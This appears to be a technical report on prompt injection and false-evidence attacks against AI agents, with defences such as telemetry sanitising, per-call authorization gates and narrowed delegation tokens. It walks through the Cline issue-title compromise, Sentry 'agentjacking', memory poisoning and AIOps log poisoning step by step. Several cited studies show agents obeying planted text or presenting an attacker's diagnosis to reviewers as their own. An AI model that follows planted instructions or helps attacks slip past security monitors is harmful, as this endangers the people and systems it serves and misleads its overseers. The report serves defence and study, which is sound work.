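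1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in its title. GitHub starts the agent automatically, and the title goes straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The model produces a tool call to install a software package that the attacker controls. The installation runs the attacker's code, which the model has no chance to inspect.
3. That code puts altered files in a cache that the project's automated jobs share.
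4. During the night, the job that publishes test releases loads those files. The attacker's code now runs inside that job and copies its publishing tokens.

Although the agent never held the publishing tokens and its GitHub token had restricted permissions, it could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. That gave a stranger access to the shared cache, and from there to a job with much greater authority. The tokens for test releases could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

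Khan tried the first two steps on his own copy of the repository, and the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, complied every time. He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the team, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline acted within 30 minutes of publication, according to Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. Cline removed the agent, stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and replaced its credentials.

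However, Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry where it publishes its command-line tool. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorized version of the tool. They could have published something much more harmful, but the only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, and Grith estimates that it affected about 4,000 machines. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service.

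The thief probably got the token through the agent, but this is less well documented than the flaw or the tampered release. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, someone found Khan's test code before he published his findings, then used it on Cline's triage agent to steal the token. Grith gives a similar account. Khan saw signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but he doesn't claim to know. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method.

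Cline said it was working on a safer design for any future triage agent, with stricter limits on privileges and on access to secrets.

### Tool descriptions and tool results

An agent's tools bring text into the context in two ways. The first is the tool's description, which states what the tool does and what arguments it takes. The tool's publisher writes the description, and the harness puts it in the prompt at the start of the task, so an instruction hidden there reaches the model even if the agent never calls the tool. The user has little reason to read the description, and if the tool runs on the publisher's server, the publisher can change the description later.

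The second is the result of a tool call. A tool from an honest publisher can still pass on text from a stranger. In June 2026, the company Tenet Security demonstrated this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can use Sentry's public interface to submit a fake error report containing instructions formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to look into unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report and may run the attacker's code on the developer's machine.

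Tenet, which called the attack "agentjacking", told Infosecurity Magazine (*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*) that the agent cannot tell whether the report came from a real crash or an attacker. The developer sees the agent working on a bug, as requested. The command runs with the developer's own rights, so the operating system allows it.

Tenet found 2,388 organizations that an attacker could send fake error reports to, and saw more than 100 agents act on such reports in controlled tests. An attack would succeed only where someone had also connected an agent to Sentry and let it run commands. A sandbox, restricted network access or a rule that a person must approve each command could interrupt the attack or limit the damage, so Tenet's claim that no existing security control catches it seems doubtful. Sentry acknowledged Tenet's report but declined to fix the underlying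 problem, so the teams that connect agents to it have to add such controls themselves.

### Memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or lessons from earlier tasks. An attacker who gets an instruction into those notes does not need the agent to read the malicious document again.

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attack can survive a reset of the assistant through a simple memory tool. A planted instruction made the assistant save part of the attack to memory. After the reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which compromised it again.

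Later attacks plant instructions in an agent's memory. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions that enter memory through a single untrusted tool result, such as an email. The instruction does nothing until the user discusses a sensitive topic like personal finance, and then the agent sends the private information to the attacker. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) presents MemGhost, an attack designed to plant a memory without the user noticing. The paper tests it on agents built with OpenClaw and the Claude Code Agent SDK, which store their memory in ordinary files.

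The saved text can also look like a fact. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint found that a web page or document could plant a fake supplier, support contact or security rule, which the agent would present as fact months later. Forcepoint sells security products, and the finding came from its own analysis, not a reported attack on a customer.

Memory that persists between sessions makes an attack harder to trace. The agent may do nothing visibly wrong when it reads the attacker's document, then do something harmful in a later session, when the document is no longer in its context. There, the model reads a note that looks like its own, usually with nothing to show that the content came from an outsider. Some memory systems also write their notes in a separate process after the conversation, so a filter that only checks the agent's tool calls would miss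 the planted text being saved.

### How common the attacks are

The best measurements come from the public web, because researchers can search it. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses. After they reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, 12,075 planted instructions remained on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

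Most of the people who wrote these instructions were not trying to hijack an agent with valuable privileges. Site operators placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites, and visitors posted fewer than 2%, in places such as comments. Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions. Over half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Thousands more were meant to stop AI systems from reusing the site's content or to expose automated visitors. Only 157 were meant to make a system run a destructive command, and 13 were meant to steal data.

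The instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which they asked 13 models to summarize pages containing the instructions. When the models received only a page's plain text, they followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models were the most susceptible. When the input kept more of the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google searched the same archive for its own study, published in April 2026. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the results, and had people check what remained. It mostly found pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of malicious instructions, which were generally crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from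 a very small base. Google also sells AI agents and security services, which gives it a commercial interest in how people see the threat.

Security companies have looked for individual campaigns instead. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler found two. In one, the attackers built a fake documentation page for a Python library and pushed it up the search rankings. Hidden text on the page instructed coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler, which sells protection against such attacks, tested an agent on the page with 26 models, and four made the payment. The test shows that the scam could work, but not that anyone lost money.

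These searches can miss injections aimed at infrastructure, because Common Crawl doesn't contain private inboxes, ticket queues or agents' memory files, and a search for known phrases won't find an instruction written for one particular company. The low numbers are good evidence that the public web is not yet full of dangerous injections, but they are of very little use for estimating how often somebody tries one on a system like Cline's triage agent.

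### The contractor's ticket

At the water utility, the contractor can reach the agent through the form the utility gives him for reporting problems at station B. The agent reads his report when the engineer makes a routine request to deal with the open tickets. The contractor doesn't need search rankings or a fake website, and he doesn't need to know when the engineer will ask.

Suppose someone adds a line to a ticket telling the agent to raise the setpoint. If the agent follows it, the level changes and the engineer sees only a message that the agent has dealt with the tickets. The instruction could also be in a supplier's data sheet attached to the ticket, which the engineer is even less likely to open.

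Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested a similar case. They had five models produce industrial documents from source material, including work orders from sensor logs and technicians' maintenance notes. When they hid an instruction in the source document, the text or change it asked for appeared in the output in 57% of trials. The rate varied widely between models. Three of the five, all small open models, followed most of the instructions, while a Claude Sonnet model followed about 11% of those hidden in documents or added to the prompt. But even that model complied with 45% of the instructions to replace correct information with false information. Watson and colleagues suggest that these instructions look like ordinary corrections, which is also how a contractor's request for a new tank level would look.

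Their models only wrote documents, so somebody could have caught the error before it reached any equipment, whereas the utility's agent can change the setpoint itself.

If the agent has a memory, the contractor could also target that. His ticket might lead the agent to save a note that his firm's recommended levels for station B are already approved. The agent changes nothing that day, and the engineer closes the ticket. A month later, another engineer asks the agent to review the settings at station B, and it applies the levels in the note. The control system's log shows a valid change by the service account, and the transcript of the review doesn't contain the contractor's ticket.

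## False logs and sensor readings

The contractor's warning about station B contained false evidence but no order. False evidence is untrusted content that misreports the facts so that the agent's own task leads it to a harmful action. Logs, like tickets, can contain false evidence. If the pump log falsely records that a supply pump keeps failing, the agent may raise the tank's setpoint to build up a reserve, as a careful operator might. A tank already close to its limit could then overflow.

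Separating instructions from data would not help. A model that followed only the engineer's instructions would still use the pump log as data and, because the log is wrong, would still raise the setpoint.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) proposes that agents borrow methods from automated fact-checking, such as looking for outside evidence and judging how trustworthy each source is.

### Repair agents that read manipulated logs

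Companies have started to use agents to diagnose and repair faults in their computer systems, a practice known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents work from telemetry, which means the logs, metrics, traces and sensor readings that operators use to observe a system's state. (A trace records the path of one request through the parts of a system.)

Outsiders can write to some of this telemetry. When a request to a web application fails, the application often records part of what the visitor sent, because engineers need it to find the fault. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, showed how an attacker with no account and no inside knowledge could use this to choose the agent's repair:

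1. The attacker examines the application's public interface and picks a repair that would weaken its security.
2. He sends requests that fail. They contain a false explanation of the failures and a repair that seems to fit it, and the application records this text in its telemetry.
3. The failures set off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent collects telemetry, finds the explanation, and recommends or carries out the repair.
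5. The attacker exploits the weakness that the repair created.

The planted text combines false evidence with a suggested action, but the agent keeps its original task throughout. In one demonstration, the agent looked at network errors and memory use before it reached the logs, then presented the attacker's explanation as its own diagnosis. It added the exact version of the server software, which the planted text had not mentioned. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details make a false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

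The researchers tested the attack on three applications from AIOpsLab, a standard test suite for these agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service, all running without faults. They combined these with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs to make 36 configurations, and ran each one five times. On average, the agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of these 180 trials.

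| What varied | Setting | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct (a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls) | 91% |
| | Flash (adds supervision and learns from past failures) | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Add the attacker's software source | 88% |
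| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |
| | Return to a version with known flaws | 93% |

The differences between applications came mostly from their record-keeping. In the hotel service's traces, an outsider could influence only the URLs, and URL encoding garbled the planted text. The online shop produced so much other telemetry that the agent sometimes didn't read the planted records.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's final recommendation matched the attacker's intended repair. Another model judged this, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 trials by hand. The 90% figure therefore measures what agents decided to do, and some companies would have an engineer review the decision before anyone acted on it.

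The attack also worked without an alert. Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination, still proposed the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs when it inspected the applications on a schedule.

For comparison, they replaced the false explanation with ten standard injection prompts of the kind that circulate online. They ran each three times on the configuration that had been easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest. Of three commercial or academic detectors tested on the false explanations, two missed all of them and the third caught 15%.

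The comparison shows that these models had learned to reject crude, well-known prompts. Other orders might still work, because the researchers tried only ten and did not tailor them to the application.

### Newer models

The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in that study date from August 2024 and April 2025, so current models might do better. GPT-4.1 was already harder to fool than GPT-4o.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is the closest newer test of repair agents, although it planted commands in cloud logs instead of false explanations. In April 2026, Shah gave eight models 32 planted texts, five times each, and told them to investigate and fix problems. An attack counted as successful if the first dangerous command the agent tried to run matched the planted one word for word. Attacks succeeded in 86.2% of trials with Llama 3.3 70B, 52.5% with GPT-4o, 8.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and none with Claude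 Sonnet 4.6. When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, the rate fell to 30% for Llama and below 2% for every other model.

Sonnet scored zero, but the planted text probably still influenced it. It tried to run other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials with planted logs, but in none when Shah gave it harmless logs. Opus tried dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs (18%) as with planted ones (15.6%). Its problem seems to be a general readiness to make changes, which would give an operator reason to worry even without an attacker.

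Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, come closer to testing false evidence by itself. They asked agents questions about small tables of business data, such as which shop had the highest revenue. Software between the agent and its tools then changed a result, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong shop. The tool reported no error, the original table stayed correct, and the changed result contained no instructions.

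Across three software frameworks, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 97–100% of 34 numerical tasks correctly when their tools returned correct results, and 68–85% when the results were false. With GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy fell from 97–100% to 32–62%. A wrong answer about shop revenue is much less serious than a wrong repair, and the agents had no reason to expect tampering. But both models are newer than those in the AIOps study, and plausible false numbers still often misled them.

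Rerunning the task helped when only the first result was false, because the second run could read the correct data. Tao and Yin then falsified some of the later results. Agents sometimes checked their answer, received more false evidence, and kept the wrong conclusion.

### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. Before the agent starts work, the defender sends requests containing a unique marker to every part of the application, then searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model drafts a template for each type of record with such a field, and software checks that the template correctly identifies the text that outsiders can control.

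During normal operation, AIOpsShield compares incoming telemetry with the templates and replaces any text supplied by outsiders with neutral labels. For example, a strange username in a failed login record becomes "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty failures.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To check whether the missing text made the agent worse at its job, they also gave it 12 ordinary repair tasks, three times each with and without the defence. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. This is reassuring, but the test was small, and the agent never solved five of the tasks in either condition, so only the other seven could have shown a loss.

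Replacing outsiders' text with a placeholder such as "Text 7" suits logs because a programmer has already written most of each record. The record of a failed login contains the time and an error code, and the visitor supplies only a name, which an engineer can usually do without when looking for the fault. In a maintenance ticket, the contractor writes the description of the fault himself. If the utility replaced that description with a placeholder, the agent would know only that he had reported something.

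He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, take the same idea further by having applications produce typed records from the start. Each record states a change or a measurement in fixed fields, and any free text goes into separate storage that the agent must ask for. They tested 50 planted orders on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The orders took over the agent 39 times with ordinary text logs, 31 times with a common structured format and never with the new one. In 48 of the 50 trials with the new format, the agent reached its diagnosis without asking for the free text. He and Yu were testing their own system, and an application's developers have to adopt it before anyone else can benefit.

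Both defences have gaps. AIOpsShield protects only the fields that the defender finds, and some records may have too little structure for a template. It also removes text but not the events behind it, so a visitor who causes hundreds of failures still creates an alert and an accurate record of them, from which the agent could draw the wrong conclusion. He and Yu's format adds digital signatures, which show that a known program produced a record and that nobody altered it afterwards. The signature would still be valid if a broken or tampered gauge had given the program a false number.

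### Making an agent miss an attack

Attackers can also use false logs to keep an agent from acting. Security teams use language models to read records of suspicious activity, and attackers' own actions determine part of what those records contain. An intruder who has no authority to dismiss an alert about himself may therefore be able to get the model to dismiss it.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured this with GPT-4o mini in May 2026. For each test, they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and planted text in the attack entries. The model had to classify each entry, summarize it, or recommend a response. They counted the attacker as successful if the model classified an attack as harmless, hid or downplayed it in a summary, or advised against acting on it.

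| Task | Attacker's success with no defences | With the strongest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the entry | 21% | 12% |
| Summarizing it | 38% | 16% |
| Recommending a response | 21% | 8% |
| Average | 26.6% | 11.8% |

The strongest defence marked the log fields as untrusted and limited the model to a few fixed answers. For classification, marking the fields alone cut the rate to 8%, but the rate was 12% with both measures. Fixed answers limit the wording of the model's output, but the model still reads the planted text before choosing one.

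These averages are also well below the worst case, because they include some kinds of planted text that hardly ever worked. The most effective kind spoiled 96% of summaries with no defences and 38% with the strongest one. The spoiled summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. They almost never called it harmless outright, so a monitor that looked only for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of them.

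Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model, without tools, on artificial logs. Their planted text included instructions as well as false statements, so the study only partly tests false evidence. Their results also give a good reason not to apply old success rates to new models. A simulated analyst they had built from results in earlier papers predicted that one kind of planted text would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but the real model missed none of them.

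A larger test found higher success rates. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, planted instructions in 2,569 of 12,847 log entries and tested them on three commercial models. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together reduced the success rate to 8.4%. The researchers also describe the weakness as a confused deputy problem and recommend that people continue to oversee critical security decisions.

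### Two gauges that agree

When a physical sensor such as a tank gauge sends a false number, the whole message is false, and there is no outsider's text to remove from it. The usual protection is to install another gauge.

Suppose the tank at station B has two gauges, each accurate to within 5 centimetres, and the water is 4 metres deep. Two working gauges can differ by at most 10 centimetres. If somebody makes one of them report 3 metres, they differ by about a metre, and simple software can raise an alarm. The software can't determine which gauge is wrong, but the agent or the engineer knows not to trust either one until somebody has checked them.

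If somebody makes both gauges report 3 metres, the readings agree and the alarm doesn't sound. The second gauge then makes things worse, because it seems to confirm the first reading when the agent checks. Similarly, in Tao and Yin's experiment with repeated false results, checking could lead the agent back to the same mistake.

A third, accurate gauge would restore the alarm unless the software settles conflicting readings by majority vote. In that case, it would reject the accurate reading and keep the two false ones.

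Power grids have a more general version of this problem. Operators can't measure everything they need to know about a grid directly, so they estimate it from many meters and check whether the readings fit together. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter showed how false readings can pass that check. The simplified model of the grid is

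$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $x$ is the state of the grid, a list of $n$ unknown quantities such as the voltage angle at each node. The list $z$ contains $m$ meter readings, where $m$ is larger than $n$. The matrix $H$ describes how the state determines the readings, and $e$ contains the small error in each reading.

The operator's software finds the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, using least squares. It then calculates the residual, which is the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain:

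$$r = z - H\hat{x}$$

A large residual suggests that some meter is wrong, and the software raises an alarm.

Now suppose an attacker picks any list of errors $c$ that he would like to introduce into the estimate, and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The software receives

$$z' = z + Hc = H(x + c) + e$$

These are exactly the readings that honest meters would give if the state were $x + c$. The best estimate therefore moves to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

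$$r' = (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The estimate is wrong by $c$, but the residual is unchanged, so the false readings pass the test whenever the original ones would have, however strict the test is.

The two tank gauges are the smallest example. The only unknown is the water level, which both gauges measure directly, so $H$ is a column of two ones. Choosing $c = -1$ metre subtracts a metre from both readings. Subtracting a metre from only one reading does not have the form $Hc$, so it changes the residual.

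The attacker needs to know $H$ and control every meter whose reading must change. At each meter he doesn't control, $Hc$ must be zero, which gives one equation for $c$. If there are fewer than $n$ such meters, some nonzero $c$ always satisfies all the equations. An attacker who controls any $m - n + 1$ meters can therefore always find a false state that passes the test. For the tank, that number is $2 - 1 + 1 = 2$. On a grid he may need far fewer, because a change at one node affects only the meters near it.

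The same reasoning gives the operator a defence. If he protects enough meters to work out the whole state from them alone, the only $c$ that satisfies the equations is zero, and every attack of this kind shows up in the residual. One protected gauge would be enough for the tank, provided it was actually independent of the other. If both gauges send their readings through the same controller, anyone who takes over the controller can change both at once.

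Other measurements can also act as a check. If water enters a tank with a floor area of 100 square metres at 50 cubic metres an hour and leaves at 30, the level should rise by 20 centimetres an hour. A gauge that shows the level falling conflicts with the flow meters. Because this test compares changes, it would not reveal a gauge that had always read a metre too low.

### From servers to physical equipment

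None of the experiments above included operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor and control equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Pasquini and colleagues attacked agents that maintained web applications, Tao and Yin's agents analysed tables, and the power-grid result is a proof that involves no language model. It is therefore an inference that an agent controlling a pump would also act on false readings and cause physical harm.

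The inference is reasonable because the agent's loop is the same whether a number comes from a server or a tank, and a model that receives only the number can't check whether it is true. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* offers some support, since its models often accepted false corrections to industrial technical documents, but those models didn't control anything. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) lists among its threats an attacker who plants log text to make a model recommend action against a healthy machine, and notes that a wrong action in OT has safety consequences. The paper describes this attack as something a defence should prevent, and its own design lets the model choose only from a list of approved commands.

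*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews work up to August 2026 on agents for networks and IT systems. It finds fairly strong evidence about agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence about agents that change configurations or run without supervision.

Operational technology (OT) may differ from web applications, partly because its engineers have long had to plan for bad readings. An ordinary automatic controller would act on a false gauge reading too, so a tank might have a mechanical float switch that stops the pump at a fixed height regardless of the software's reading. An agent with a wider choice of actions than a simple controller can do more damage, but it can also do more checking, by comparing the gauge with the flow meters or asking somebody to look at the tank. Whether the added risk or the added checking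 matters more will depend on how the utility sets the agent up.

Sensor readings are also harder to falsify than log entries. Anyone on the internet can trigger an error that a web application logs, but a level gauge doesn't record user input. The contractor could file a misleading ticket in a minute. To falsify the readings from both gauges at station B, he would have to tamper with the gauges or the network that carries their readings. If the agent gets the readings from the utility's database instead of directly from the gauges, the contractor might find it easier to alter them there, which would give the agent false values for both gauges even though the gauges worked correctly.

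## How credentials and delegation turn a deceived agent into a harmful one

Suppose the deception has worked. The water utility's agent has read the contractor's ticket, and the model has produced a tool call to raise the tank level at station B. Nothing has changed at the station yet. What happens next depends on the harness, the credential it attaches to the call, and the control system that receives the command.

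### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

Before a harness runs a tool call, it usually checks that the tool the model named exists and that the arguments have the right form, for example that the station is text and the level is a number. A call to set station B to 4.8 metres passes both checks, and so does a call to set it to 48 metres. Neither check covers whether the engineer is allowed to set that tank to that level.

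Per-call authorization checks, outside the model, whether a principal may make a particular tool call with its argument values. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) contrasts this with "capability gating", which only determines which tools an agent can use. (The term is unrelated to capabilities in Hardy's sense.) If a developer gives an agent a refund tool and the software accepts whatever amount and destination the model supplies, the developer has left the authorization decision to the model.

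Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three products for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of the three had a default check that inspects the argument values in a model's call before the tool runs and blocks the call if anything is wrong.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the form of the input, and run the tool. A person approves the call only if the developer has added that step. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and doesn't treat it as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer choose which actions to expose and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other values the model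 supplied.

In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a mock merchant system and gave it a fixed tool call that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call. The demonstration did not measure how often a model would produce such a call, which varies widely between models.

*Delegation Without Trust* reports a similar gap in a partly different set of products. Its findings come from tests of a scripted agent in LangGraph, the code of two other frameworks (CrewAI and AutoGen), and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The three frameworks had no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools, while MCP had partial ones. The paper comes from VotalAI, a company that sells such controls, but the two analyses agree on LangGraph, the only framework both examined.

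None of these frameworks is presented as an authorization system. They leave authorization to the developer, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report the gap as a vulnerability in any of them. The audit covered only public code, so it would have missed any further checks on Stripe's own servers. The risk is that a developer sees a restricted list of tools and assumes the framework also checks how the agent uses them.

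### A gate between the model and the tool

Mellafe Zuvic also built a gate, called ScopeGate, that sits between the model and its tools. It compares each call with a policy that the operator has written, in this order:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** If the policy restricts an argument to certain values, the call must use one of them. The utility could restrict the station to B, for example.
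3. **Money ceiling.** The amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and a set limit. The utility would need a similar rule for tank levels.
4. **Idempotency.** Some calls need a key, supplied by trusted software, that identifies the request so that the system doesn't carry it out twice.
5. **Default deny.** The gate allows only calls that pass every stage, and it treats an error in its own code as a refusal.

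An early version of the gate had a flaw in how it compared an amount with the ceiling. Computers represent undefined results with a value called NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something is false. The early version rejected amounts above the ceiling, so it let NaN through. The current version requires the amount to be within the range, and NaN fails that test.

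ScopeGate blocked the payout call that LangChain had run, because the attacker's account was not on the merchant's list. It also blocked all 48 calls in a fixed set of bypass attempts. In another test, a model playing the attacker had 40 rounds to get past the gate and received the reasons for each refusal. The gate blocked all 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts and allowed its two harmless calls. The other nine rounds produced malformed output. The gate also allowed all ten calls in a test of legitimate requests.

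These tests are very small. Even if the 29 attempts had been a random sample of everything an attacker might try, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. The same calculation for the ten legitimate calls gives a false refusal rate of up to about 26%. Neither set was a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. A better reason to trust the gate is that its decision procedure is about 20 lines long and contains no language model, so a programmer can read it and see what it will do.

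The gate protects only tools whose calls pass through it, and its protection depends on its policy. If the agent could add to the list of approved accounts, an attacker's text could lead it to approve an account and then pay it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore argues that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. This rules out a policy that a model drafts before the agent starts work, and the policy must also stay fixed during a conversation. The utility would break the rule against model output if it had a model read the supplier manuals and fill in the permitted tank levels, because someone who altered a manual could then influence both the request and the limit on it.

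### Shared accounts and forwarded tokens

A gate can apply the right policy only if the request identifies who made it, and systems often drop that information when they pass a request on. The engineer logs in to the utility's agent by name, but the control system receives only the service account's identity, which is the same for everyone who uses the agent.

Many MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools, have this problem. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain that the server usually holds the credentials, so the database or service behind it receives only the server's identity. Some servers don't check who is calling. Many others obtain authorization once, store it and reuse it for all later calls, including those from other agents. Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 servers and found missing, stored or reused authorization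 in 46.4% of them. The figure counts insecure designs, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

Other servers are open to anyone who can reach them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication. Most of the open servers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records. Another 29% of the total used a fixed token or key, and the remaining 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. Zhou and colleagues could test 119 of the OAuth servers end to end, and all had at least one flaw.

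With OAuth, the program receives an access token meant for a particular service, and it is risky for another service to accept that token. Suppose the agent has a token for the utility's ticket server, which forwards the same token to the control system. The control system may rely on the ticket server to have checked the token, when it hasn't. The control system's log may also show the wrong source for the request, which makes an attack harder to investigate. Anyone who steals the token from one service can also use it at the other.

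The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits this. A server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must not pass on the token it received. To call the control system, the ticket server must get a separate token. These rules affect a great deal of software, since Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP's development kits a month. But the rules help only where developers follow them, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) made authorization optional.

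The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy" for a narrower problem with consent. Some MCP servers connect many programs to an outside service under a single ID. Once a user has approved that ID, the outside service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker can then register a program with the MCP server and send the user a link that requests access for it. If the user clicks the link, the attacker gets access to the user's account without the user's consent. The MCP server can prevent this by asking the user to approve each program separately.

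Even a perfectly managed token omits most of the information a gate needs. Surapani and colleagues point out that an OAuth permission such as "read files" doesn't specify which task the files are for or when the task ends. Similarly, a token that let the utility's agent change setpoints wouldn't specify the level or whether the engineer had asked for a change.

### A version that access control solved

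Cloud computing has its own confused deputy problem, and ordinary access control can solve it. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives an example with Amazon's CloudTrail service, which records activity in a customer's account, and its S3 service, which stores files in containers called buckets. A company gives CloudTrail permission to write logs to its bucket. CloudTrail also serves other customers, so a stranger who learns the bucket's name can set CloudTrail to send logs from the stranger's own account there. S3 accepts the logs because the request comes from CloudTrail, which has permission.

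This is nearly the same as what happened at Tymshare, with the bucket in place of the billing file. To prevent it, Amazon has CloudTrail include in each request the account it is working for. The company then adds a condition to the bucket's policy requiring that account to be its own. A request CloudTrail makes on the stranger's behalf carries the stranger's account number, so S3 rejects it.

AWS has a similar solution for outside firms. Suppose a firm monitors costs for many AWS customers, and each customer gives it the name of a role (a set of permissions) to use in that customer's account. A dishonest customer could give the firm the name of somebody else's role. To stop this from working, the firm assigns each customer a unique ID and includes it whenever it acts for that customer. The owner of the role sets it to accept only requests with the owner's ID. The dishonest customer can't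 change the ID that the firm attaches, so AWS rejects the request.

Customers still have to add these conditions to their policies. The conditions work because ordinary software keeps each customer's requests separate, so CloudTrail can always match the logs it writes to the right customer. An agent's harness can likewise record who has logged in and attach that person's identity to every tool call. But it can't attach the identity of whoever wrote a ticket to the calls that ticket prompted, because it can't determine which calls those are.

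### Delegation between agents

Authority is even harder to follow when one agent hands part of a job to another. The invoice example from Surapani and colleagues shows where the control fails:

1. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read.
2. The agent reads a message that asks for a payment.
3. It passes the request to a finance agent, but doesn't pass on the restriction to reading.
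4. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
5. The payment service checks the credential and makes the payment.

The restriction disappeared at step 3 because nothing in the credential recorded it.

A safer system would put the restriction in the credential and let each agent pass on only some or all of the rights it had received. If $S_0$ is the set of actions that the user allows for the task, and $S_1, S_2, \dots$ are the sets that each successive agent receives, then

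$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2 \supseteq \cdots$$

In the invoice example, $S_0$ contains only read access, so the finance agent can't receive permission to make payments during this task, whatever the message says. To prevent payment, the agent must also have no broader credential of its own to use instead.

Tokens called macaroons can enforce this. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, such as "only station B" or "only until 6 p.m.", and a signature. Any holder can add a condition and calculate a new signature from the condition and the old signature. The old signature is practically impossible to recover from the new one, so an agent that receives only the narrowed token can't remove the condition. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons to pass rights between agents without contacting the original issuer each time.

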